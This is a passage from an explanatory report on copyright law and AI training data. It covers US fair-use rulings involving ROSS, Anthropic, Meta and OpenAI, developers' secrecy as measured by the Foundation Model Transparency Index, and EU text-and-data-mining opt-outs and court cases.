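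Madigan's worry seems justified for some developers but not others. A company that trains a coding assistant on a rival's manuals, or a news summariser on a newspaper's archive, is in a similar position to ROSS. A company that trains a general chatbot on novels can still argue that its product does something a novel doesn't.

The court also said that ROSS's conduct counted against it, to the extent that good faith matters. ROSS had tried to use a law firm's Westlaw login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and an employee had posed as a lawyer in solo practice. On appeal, ROSS accepted responsibility for its contractors' copying, so developers that pay outside firms to write or label examples have a reason to check how those firms work.

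The judges' views on the fourth factor leave developers with conflicting guidance:

| Claimed harm | Alsup, on Anthropic | Chhabria, on Meta | ROSS rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output repeats the work | The authors did not claim it | Llama repeated at most about 50 words | ROSS showed users only court opinions |
| The owner loses training licence fees | Does not count | Does not count | Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*, counted it at trial |
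| The product competes with the work | Does not count | Could win the case, with evidence | Counted, because ROSS aimed to replace Westlaw |

Judge Bibas left fair use to a jury in 2023, then reversed himself in February 2025 on the same facts. A developer that asked its lawyers about the case in 2024 would have received advice that was wrong a few months later.

### What discovery exposed

According to the plaintiffs' court filings and Chhabria's opinion, Meta staff discussed a nine-figure budget for book licences in 2023 but learned that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, the team got approval to use Library Genesis. One engineer wrote in an internal message that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The plaintiffs said that Meta later downloaded over 80 terabytes through Anna's Archive,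 a search engine for shadow libraries.

One condition in a memo on the approval was that Meta would not mention Library Genesis publicly. In another message, a manager warned that licensing even one book would weaken the company's fair-use defence. This warning follows the reasoning of the Texaco case. The two documents show that the law can discourage both disclosure and payment, because once Meta had decided to rely on fair use, admitting what it had copied and paying for similar works both carried legal risk.

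OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 identified two of its book collections only as "Books1" and "Books2". The authors' lawsuit revealed that the company called them LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally. OpenAI said it stopped training on them in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because it was no longer using them. The two employees who had built them had left. When the authors asked for more information, OpenAI said its discussions with lawyers about the deletion were confidential. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up that protection by offering a reason for the deletion and then withdrawing it. She ordered the company to hand over its messages about the deletion. OpenAI disputed the order.

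Discovery in the authors' lawsuit against Anthropic revealed a co-founder's downloads and the company's later switch to buying books. Music publishers who were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics learned from that case that it had used file-sharing networks. This led them to file a second suit in January 2026, seeking over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs.

### Are records dangerous to keep?

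A cautious lawyer could conclude from these cases that developers should write less down. The authors got their best evidence from the Meta messages. Good records of the data can also hurt a developer. Alsup allowed a class action over the two shadow libraries partly because their catalogues let the authors match files to titles and owners. He refused one for Books3, whose records were poorer.

But the developer has to prove fair use, and that takes evidence. Anthropic won that part of the case with its records of buying and scanning print books, while Alsup counted its withdrawn spreadsheet against it. Deleting data did not protect OpenAI either. The authors could no longer inspect the collections, but they could dispute why the company had deleted them. If it did so because it feared a lawsuit, that would support a finding of wilful infringement, which raises the maximum award per work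 from $30,000 to $150,000. Federal rules also allow a judge to tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company that destroyed them to keep them from its opponent. Once a suit begins, a court may stop the developer from deleting data. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that its users had deleted, and the order lasted until September.

A developer therefore benefits from keeping records of lawful acquisition. Records that someone knew the data was pirated increase its legal risk, although most of that risk comes from the acquisition itself. The rules still leave a developer some room to protect itself by staying ignorant, as a disclosure mandate can. It can keep few notes and routinely delete files long before anyone threatens to sue. Companies that did this successfully would leave little trace in court files, so the known cases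 probably overstate how often poor record-keeping fails to protect a developer.

### Is clean provenance worth paying for?

If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, an illustrative figure, the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid. But the company could not have known in advance which books would lead to claims, and replacing all seven million files with purchased copies would have cost $140 million. At that price, buying is cheaper than piracy if the chance of such a settlement is more than about 9%.

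For a rich company in 2026, buying books clearly makes more financial sense. The choice was harder in 2021, when Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, which would not have covered the books. By the month it agreed to settle, investors valued it at $183 billion, and the settlement came to less than 1% of that. Like the music companies that copied first and licensed later, Anthropic could pay once it had become rich. ROSS closed in 2021 before reaching that point, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

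Meta's case is the main evidence that developers do not need to pay for books, because Meta used shadow libraries and still won on training. However, only 13 authors were suing, and the ruling does not bind anyone else who wants to sue. A developer that buys its books does not have to rely on getting a judge who rules as Judge Chhabria did in Meta's case.

Alsup's ruling gives developers a clear lawful way to acquire books, because they can buy copies, but it helps them much less with the rest of a training corpus. Web pages are not sold second-hand, and a photograph or news article is often available only from its owner, on the owner's terms.

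### The OpenAI cases and the Justice Department

In April 2025 a judicial panel combined the main suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The facts are harder for the defendants than in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. *The New York Times* alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles almost word for word, so Stein will have to address copying in outputs. He must also follow the Texaco decision on licensing markets, and news publishers can cite existing licensing deals, including OpenAI's with News Corp and the *Times*'s own with Amazon. The *Times* wants the court to order the destruction of models that incorporate its work, which goes far beyond the remedies in the Anthropic settlement.

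On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI by filing a statement of interest, which gives the government's opinion in a case between other parties and which the judge does not have to follow. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department said training is fair use and that rules burdening American AI companies threaten national security by helping foreign rivals. The department added that licensing costs would leave only the largest technology companies able to train models. A spokesman for the *Times* replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies that simply needed to pay.

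National security is not one of the four factors, although judges may consider the public benefit of a use. The argument about licensing costs fits the law better, but it needs evidence of what licences would cost smaller companies, and the defendants here are among the richest firms in the field. The statement has had little visible effect in court so far. ROSS cited it to its own judges, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support ROSS, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. ROSS lost before the end of the month. The suits against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026.

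### Who gains from the uncertainty?

Developers have a good argument that legal uncertainty hurts them. Because damages are set per work and don't depend on actual loss, a company with millions of files can be bankrupted over a question on which judges disagree. Anthropic won on the question of training but still settled, because a trial over the pirated library might have cost it many times more. A startup may not survive long enough to get a ruling, and ROSS had been closed for five years when its appeal ended.

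Rightsholders answer that delay benefits developers, who keep training while the cases run, and that courts can't easily remove a book from a finished model. If Chhabria is right about dilution, some of the harm falls on writers who never find an audience, and damages awarded years later will not reach them. He responded to the claim that paying for works would stop AI development by saying that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars would find a way to compensate copyright owners.

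Uncertainty about whether training is fair use brings rightsholders money. A developer sure of winning in court would pay only for convenient access to a work, but one that fears losing will also pay for permission. A final ruling that all training is fair use would end payments for permission. The uncertainty helps a newspaper group, which can threaten to sue and negotiate a licence, more than a novelist who never registered her copyright. She cannot claim the per-work damages that led Anthropic to settle, so a developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit from her.

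## Is secrecy caused by legal risk or by competition?

Until early 2023, developers published much of the information that authors now seek through discovery. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it listed five sources of training text and their shares: 60% from filtered Common Crawl pages, 22% from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 8% from each of two book collections with uninformative names, and 3% from Wikipedia.

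In October 2020 a programmer, Shawn Presser, released Books3, made from the contents of the shadow library Bibliotik, so that people outside OpenAI could train models on books too. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, included it in The Pile, a collection of 22 datasets totalling over 800 gigabytes, and stated in its paper where the books came from. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) points out that the overwhelming majority of books are not in the public domain, so a large collection is hard to license. Books3 stayed online until August 2023, when a Danish anti-piracy group got its host to remove it.

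Meta disclosed that it had trained its first Llama model on Books3. *LLaMA*, published in February 2023, reported that Books3 and Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, together supplied 4.5% of the training text. It called Books3 "publicly available" and said that Meta had used only data "compatible with open sourcing". The paper gave enough detail for *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training corpus, to report the number of Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used and list the software licences that covered the code in its training data.

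A month later, OpenAI took a different approach in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), writing only that it had used publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. It withheld the model's size (its number of parameters), the hardware, the computing power and the construction of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that training data was a kind of technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the number of parameters.

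Other companies followed by disclosing less about their training data. In 2022 Google had published the percentage of each type of text in PaLM's training data, but for PaLM 2, in May 2023, it listed only the types. In July Meta described the corpus for Llama 2 as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and gave its size, two trillion tokens, without naming any datasets. Meta's researchers did not explain why they disclosed less than before.

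### The first lawsuits

The lawsuits began in the same period. In November 2022 programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot. Artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023, and Getty sued Stability AI in the United States in February. Authors first sued OpenAI on 28 June 2023, and on 7 July Silverman, Kadrey and a third author sued OpenAI and Meta.

OpenAI was therefore already a defendant when it stopped describing its data, though no author had sued it yet. Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after the authors' suit. That suit probably came too late to explain the change, but Meta's lawyers could have learned from the earlier ones. The dates fit a commercial explanation just as well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the Copilot suit, and ChatGPT's success gave all developers a stronger reason to hide their methods from rivals.

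The lawsuits show that naming a dataset was risky. The complaint against Meta quoted the LLaMA paper's mention of Books3, then used EleutherAI's paper to trace the books to Bibliotik. Bloomberg, Nvidia, Apple and MosaicML had also said publicly that they had trained a model on The Pile or another collection containing Books3. Between October 2023 and September 2025, authors sued Bloomberg, Nvidia, Apple and Databricks, which had since bought MosaicML.

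### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The best figures on secrecy come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times. (A foundation model is much the same as a general-purpose AI model.) The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what it has disclosed about its flagship model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. The 2025 edition was still the newest on the project's website almost a year later.

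*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its distribution and use. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, agreed 89% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their records, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. Companies earn points for disclosure, so one that admitted to using pirated books would earn a point for doing so.

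IBM had the highest score in 2025, at 95. Writer, which sells AI tools to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, scored 66. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored between 31 and 46. The French company Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest scores, at 14 each.

Companies did worst on the indicators on the properties of their data, which cover its size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders had access to it or could rebuild it. On average, they met 15% of these indicators, and eight of the 13 companies met none. They met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired data. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although news outlets had reported many licensing deals.

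The 17-point fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators were the same as in 2024. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. For example, a company could no longer earn a point by vaguely describing its model's capabilities and had to list those it had specifically trained for. The researchers also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from about 55 to 49.

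The earlier rise in transparency scores was also misleading, because much of it came from companies answering the researchers' questions. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Reports that the researchers had to compile themselves scored about half as much as those that companies prepared, partly because companies had never published some of the information.

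Some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its corpus in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI, which had named Microsoft as its provider of computing power in 2024, named no provider in 2025. Neither the size of a corpus nor the name of a cloud provider would help an author much in court, so copyright is an unlikely reason for withholding them.

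### Why developers might keep quiet

The common explanation for secrecy is legal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, says that fear of legal risk, especially over copyright, discourages developers from disclosing their training data. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, said only that such fears "may" do so.

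The evidence for this claim is limited. Both versions cite only *Comment to U.S Copyright Office on Data Provenance and Copyright*, a 2023 submission by Mahari, Longpre and colleagues. Its abstract concerns only datasets that people create specifically for training models, often by adding labels or comments. Mahari and colleagues argue that copying these datasets without permission is unlikely to be fair use, because developers use them for exactly the purpose their creators intended. They add that the licences attached to such datasets are often wrong or missing, so developers may be liable without knowing it. That gives developers a reason to say little about their fine-tuning data, but the abstract contains no evidence about why they do so. Longpre also co-wrote the 2025 Index and the paper that called the incentives around data documentation perverse, so these sources do not independently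 confirm one another.

The companies themselves provide better evidence. In 2024 they cited legal exposure when the Index researchers asked about data, and the memo approving Meta's use of Library Genesis made it a condition that the company not disclose this publicly.

In public, developers prefer to attribute their secrecy to competition. Choosing sources, mixing them in the right proportions and filtering out bad text takes many expensive experiments, and a rival that knew the results could skip them. For 27 of the 100 indicators in 2025, Anthropic responded that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". xAI made a trade-secret argument when it challenged California's training data law. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), OpenAI also gave commercial reasons for withholding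 the makeup of its data in the *New York Times* lawsuit, and let the plaintiffs inspect data only in "a very, very tightly controlled environment". These statements are weak evidence about motive, because a company that kept quiet to avoid being sued would be unlikely to admit it to the public or a judge.

Google cited security when it declined to answer the Index's questions about training data. It pointed to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text or images where a developer is likely to collect them. In 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini showed that this was practical. Large image datasets are lists of web links, and some of the linked domains had expired, so for about $60 the researchers could have bought control of 0.01% of a dataset's images. The risk of poisoning is a good reason to keep website addresses secret, but a poor reason to hide how much of a corpus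 consists of books, or that a developer used Common Crawl, since an attacker would already assume the developer used it.

Privacy gives developers a reason not to publish a corpus that contains personal information, but naming the datasets in it rarely exposes anyone. Data protection law often pushes developers toward disclosure, because it requires them to inform people about the use of their data.

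The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts intellectual property, competition and security as legitimate reasons for limiting disclosure, but warns that silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data. One developer can have all of these motives, so the cases that help distinguish them are those where different motives would lead it to hide different things.

### Where the explanations diverge

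If legal risk were the main cause of secrecy, developers would hide the sources that owners could sue over and publish harmless technical facts. If competition were the main cause, they would hide anything that would save a rival time. Whether they disclose parameter counts and computing power is a good test, because no author can sue over those figures.

Frontier developers also mostly hide model size and computing power. Google, Amazon, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney earned no points in 2025 for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size. Google declined to disclose its computing power, saying the numbers "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies met.

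| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

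Wan and colleagues suggest that litigation discourages companies from being open about data and that competition does the same for computing power, but their figures do not show that copyright makes companies more secretive. On average, companies disclosed slightly more about how they acquired data, where the legal risk is greatest, than about computing power, where there is hardly any. They disclosed least about the properties of the data, such as its size and languages. The comparison is rough, because some indicators are harder to meet than others, and a company can earn points on acquisition for disclosing something as harmless as the name of its web crawler.

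The two motives are easier to tell apart in the history of individual companies. In 2020 OpenAI published the proportions of its training mix and disguised only the two book collections, which it called LibGen1 and LibGen2 internally. A company trying to keep its methods from competitors would have hidden the proportions too, so legal or reputational risk better explains the disguise. By 2023 OpenAI was hiding nearly everything, as a company worried about competitors would.

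Meta's secrecy about Llama 2 was much narrower. It let people download the model and published the number of parameters, the hours of processor time and the size of the corpus, but it did not name its data sources. DeepSeek also releases its models and discloses more than most companies about computing power, but little about its data. Both companies could still have commercial reasons for saying little about their data, since someone who downloads a model cannot rebuild it without the data. At Meta, though, the Library Genesis memo makes legal risk the more likely reason.

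Developers also often say little about data they obtained lawfully. Apart from IBM, none of the companies in the Index named their main licensed sources, even though the licensors had agreed to the use. Contracts may forbid disclosure, and a company may not want rivals to know what it has bought. Adobe, which advertises the licensed data behind its Firefly image model, declined to take part in the 2025 Index. Legal risk could still contribute, because a list of licensed publishers also shows which publishers have not given permission.

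A lawsuit does not always make a developer secretive. Authors sued Nvidia in March 2024 over Books3, and in August 2025, with the case still pending, the company released most of the data behind its Nemotron Nano 2 model. Nvidia earns its money from chips, so it benefits when other companies have good data and train more models. The release was mainly web pages and synthetic data rather than the disputed books, so it carried little legal or commercial risk.

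Researchers at Renmin University of China listed Books3 among their sources in *YuLan* (2024), almost a year after book authors first sued AI developers. The researchers had little reason to fear an American court and no chatbot business to protect, so their openness is consistent with secrecy being caused by either legal risk or competition.

Permissive copyright law does not seem to be enough to make companies open. Israel's justice ministry issued an opinion in 2022 that the country's copyright law generally allows training on protected works. The Israeli company AI21 Labs scored only 25 on the Index in 2023, and the law did not change comparably before its score rose to 66. Mistral is based in France, where the EU's text and data mining exception applies, yet it earned no points on data in 2025. These examples are a weak test, because a company that trains or sells its models in the United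 States may face American lawsuits wherever its headquarters are. A Japanese company would have been a better test, but the Index included none.

Wan and colleagues conclude from the range of scores that a company's openness depends largely on how much it values openness. They reason that if industry-wide pressures determined openness, IBM could not have scored 100% on topics where others scored zero. But companies face different pressures. Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on the inputs to their models, and IBM tells its customers that some other models were trained on pirated data. IBM also builds fairly small models. It put the total cost of one version of its Granite model at $10 million, far below the cost of a frontier model, so it has less to lose by publishing its methods.

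### How much each cause explains

Nobody can say exactly how much secrecy comes from legal risk and how much from competition, because many developers have more than one reason that would be enough on its own to keep them silent. The Index can be used to set a rough upper limit on the direct effect of copyright. By a generous count, only eight of its 100 indicators cover information that could help a copyright plaintiff: how the company acquired its data, which public datasets, crawlers, licensed sources and synthetic sources it used, what subjects the data covers, and whether outsiders can inspect or rebuild it. OpenAI missed at least 31 of the 34 indicators on what goes into a model. Even if copyright explained its silence on all eight, at least 23 others would need another explanation, and competition is the most plausible one.

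Those few items matter most to authors, however, and legal risk is probably the main reason developers hide them. The evidence is strongest for pirated books, which OpenAI disguised in 2020 before it had much of a business to protect, and which Meta decided not to mention publicly. Competition is the more likely reason for hiding the proportions of a data mix and the methods used to filter it. The risk of data poisoning can justify hiding a list of websites, and privacy can justify restricting access to the data itself, but neither explains why a developer would refuse to name a book collection.

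Frontier developers would probably still hide their training recipes even if Congress made all training lawful. If they faced legal risk but no competition, they might return to what OpenAI did in 2020, when it published its recipe but obscured which books it had used.

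## How does the European opt-out rule change developers' behaviour?

In the European Union, a commercial developer may copy a work for text and data mining unless its owner has objected. This rule makes the developer's legal position clearer than in the United States, at least for works whose owners have not objected. It also gives the developer a new reason for secrecy, because an owner who knows which program collects data for a company can instruct that program not to collect their work.

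### Who may mine, and on what terms

Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 copyright directive require lawful access to the work. According to the directive's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles), this includes access through a subscription, an open licence or a freely available web page. A developer that bypasses a paywall or downloads from a shadow library has no lawful access, so neither article protects it, whether or not the owner opted out.

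A contract cannot override Article 3, the exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and miners who rely on it may keep their copies to verify their results. A company cannot simply set up a research body to use the exception, because the directive excludes any organisation that gives preferential access to its results to a company with decisive influence over it.

Under Article 4, which covers everyone else, owners who want to opt out must reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as the example, and its recitals mention metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Lawmakers left the choice of file format to the market, and seven years later developers and owners still disagree about which signals count.

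### What the AI Act adds

Before the AI Act, a developer that ignored an opt-out lost a defence against that work's owner, but the owner still had to discover the copying and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, including openly released ones. A regulator can now fine a provider for a bad policy without proving that it copied any particular book, although the Act gives authors no right to damages.

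Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, any provider selling a model in the Union should have a policy of obeying EU copyright law wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage through lower copyright standards abroad. A recital helps judges interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself, and this one is hard to reconcile with the article it explains. If EU copyright law does not govern copying in a Virginia data centre, a policy of obeying that law need not cover that copying. The best reply is that the Act regulates products, which would make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling the model in Europe, much as a foreign toy factory has to meet European safety rules.

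Providers can show compliance by following the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to write and apply a copyright policy, crawl only lawfully accessible material, respect opt-outs, reduce the risk of infringing output, and name a contact for complaints. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers and keep them away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as engaged in persistent commercial piracy. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

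The Code's promise about opt-outs covers only crawling by the signatory or on its behalf, which leaves a large gap for datasets collected by others. An earlier draft would also have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to find out whether those datasets had been collected in line with opt-outs, but the final Code dropped this.

### One website's opt-out

Suppose a regional news site has published 10,000 articles a year since January 2006. In August 2023, OpenAI announces that its training crawler is called GPTBot and will obey robots.txt, a plain text file listing the pages on a site that automated visitors should not fetch. The site's owner adds two lines to the file, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing every page. The next time GPTBot visits, it reads the file and fetches none of the articles.

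By then the site has about 175,000 articles, and other copies of them exist. Common Crawl has been archiving the web since 2008. The new lines do not name its crawler, CCBot, so they do not stop it. If the owner blocks CCBot as well, the existing archives remain. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that the archives still held articles publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove, which Common Crawl disputed. Datasets made from the archives also circulate separately. Many developers have copies of C4, a cleaned collection that Google researchers compiled from a single crawl in April 2019.

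A developer that downloads one of these datasets never visits the news site, so it never sees the robots.txt file. It still makes a new copy of the articles and needs the exception for that copy. Owners can argue that each training run also makes a new copy that needs the exception, so an opt-out added in 2023 should apply to a run in 2026 even if the developer collected the pages in 2022. Article 4 does not settle this. It lets miners keep copies for as long as the mining requires, and a developer that plans to train a new model every few months could claim that its mining is ongoing.

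Opting out does not affect models trained before August 2023 or copies on sites the owner does not control, such as a news agency's feed, a reader's blog or a pirate site.

Developers can apply opt-outs to data collected before the opt-outs were made. The Swiss universities that released the open model Apertus in September 2025 checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites from crawls going back to 2013. They estimated that this removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. A company competing to build the best model might not accept that loss voluntarily, but the loss is small enough that it would be hard to believe a developer who said this was impossible.

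### Robots.txt and its proposed successors

Martijn Koster, a web engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994 to stop crawlers overloading servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal standard in 2022. Robots.txt is a request, and according to the standard its rules do not control access, so a site that wants to keep a crawler out has to block it on the network or charge it for entry.

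Robots.txt suits copyright badly because it applies to web addresses, whereas copyright applies to works. A photographer whose pictures appear on a stock agency's site, for example, has to rely on the agency to opt out. The file also identifies crawlers by name, so an owner can block only those she has heard of unless she blocks them all, which would remove her site from search results. Google partly solved this in September 2023 with Google-Extended, a name that owners can put in the file although no crawler uses it. Google's ordinary search crawler still fetches the page, but disallowing Google-Extended opts the page out of use for Google's Gemini models.

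On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, proposed a single name for every company in a draft called *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it. A site that wanted to refuse training but share its press kit would write:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed the opt-out signal within a day, according to Moon (2026) in *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to adopt the signal and Google plans to in 2027. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to act "in the coming months" and to keep its existing crawler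 controls. Meta has made no commitment.

Owners who have already blocked AI crawlers will have to edit their files again. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that no existing rule, even one addressed to all crawlers, counts as the shared signal. Companies will also interpret the signal differently. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will apply it to grounding, in which a chatbot fetches pages while answering a question, as well as to training. Microsoft will let owners refuse training and grounding separately.

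Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. The owner of the regional news site could add the signal and still have her articles used to train the next model.

The IETF's working group has been trying to write a broader standard. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposed attaching preferences to pages as a server delivers them, but the draft expired in May 2026. Keller and Thomson (2026) are still defining the terms a preference would use in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. Some publishers were annoyed that the companies backed Kelley's draft first. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, called that decision "the antithesis" of the standards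 process.

| Signal | Where the owner puts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt rule for a named crawler | One file for the whole site | Misses crawlers the owner does not know about |
| Google-Extended | The same file | Applies only to Google |
| Shared training signal | The same file | Voluntary, and says nothing about datasets already collected |
| TDMRep, a protocol French publishers developed | The site or the individual page | Not a formal standard |
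| CAWG, a protocol for labelling media files | Inside the image, audio or video file | Other people's software often strips the label |
| Terms of service | A page of ordinary prose | Many crawlers could not interpret it |

### How many sites now restrict AI crawlers

In 2024, a team led by Shayne Longpre examined about 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets, including C4. They found that within a single year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4. The most important sources were restricted fastest, presumably because their owners had the most to sell and enough staff to notice the crawling.

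Around the start of 2026, BuzzStream, a marketing software company, checked about 100 leading news sites in the United Kingdom and the United States. It found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data, and 71% blocked at least one that fetches pages for chatbot answers. These figures cover large publishers in two countries outside the EU, so they probably overstate how much of the whole web is closed to these crawlers.

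Crawlers' compliance with opt-outs is harder to measure. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and many of those requests came from chatbots fetching pages to answer a user's question, which some companies do not regard as crawling.

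In a more recent count, ScalePost, another company that tracks AI traffic for publishers, recorded about a billion requests in 30 days from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. This low share gives no reason to think that the four companies are skipping the file, because a crawler needs to read it only about once a day, not once a page. Across the 50 or so publisher properties that ScalePost tracked, 0.15% of a billion requests is about 1,000 readings per property per day. The figure doesn't show whether the companies obey the file.

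### How the courts have read the rules

The first important European ruling concerned LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets. In 2021 LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim, holding that the German version of Article 3 allowed the copying because LAION was building a free dataset for research. Commercial developers later used the dataset, and one of them, Stability AI, had helped to pay for it. But the court saw no proof that any company had the control and preferential access that would disqualify LAION.

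The judges added that a reservation in plain language might count as machine-readable, since modern AI can understand prose. The appeal court upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter on this point. It held that LAION could also rely on the German version of Article 4, because Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably interpret such terms in 2021. The same plain-language opt-out could therefore be invalid for a copy made in 2021 but valid for one made in 2026. A developer defending an old corpus needs to know when it collected each page, and many developers lack such records.

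*Kneschke* also creates an incentive to divide the work between non-profits and companies. A non-profit can compile a dataset under Article 3, where opt-outs do not count. A company that downloads the dataset makes its own copies and must rely on Article 4 to make them lawfully, but the owner may find it hard to learn of those copies.

GEMA's case against OpenAI concerned a later stage, the trained model. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the model had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and held that storing them in its weights was itself copying. The court accepted that Article 4 can cover the copies a developer makes while preparing a corpus, because those copies serve analysis, but it considered that memorised lyrics do not serve analysis and so are not covered. OpenAI appealed.

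If higher courts agree with the Munich judges, a developer that respects every opt-out could still infringe copyright when its model memorises a song whose owner never objected. Developers would then have a strong reason to remove duplicate passages from their training data and test for memorisation, but also a reason not to publish the results.

*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them in its answers. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the company relies on an EU right that protects news publishers against online use of their publications, rather than on copyright.

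In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose an answer to the judges, advised them not to rule on training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained on the company's articles, and he did not regard training as an online use of a news publication. For completeness, he added that in his view Article 4 generally permits training on protected works.

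*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) starts from the premise that training involves copying, so developers need an exception. Szpunar then interprets the mining exception by its wording, context and purpose. The wording helps developers, because the directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data to generate information, and gives patterns and correlations only as examples. He also applies the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its owner. He finds that training under Article 4 passes, contrary to Stober and Dornis's view that the exception does not fit generative AI.

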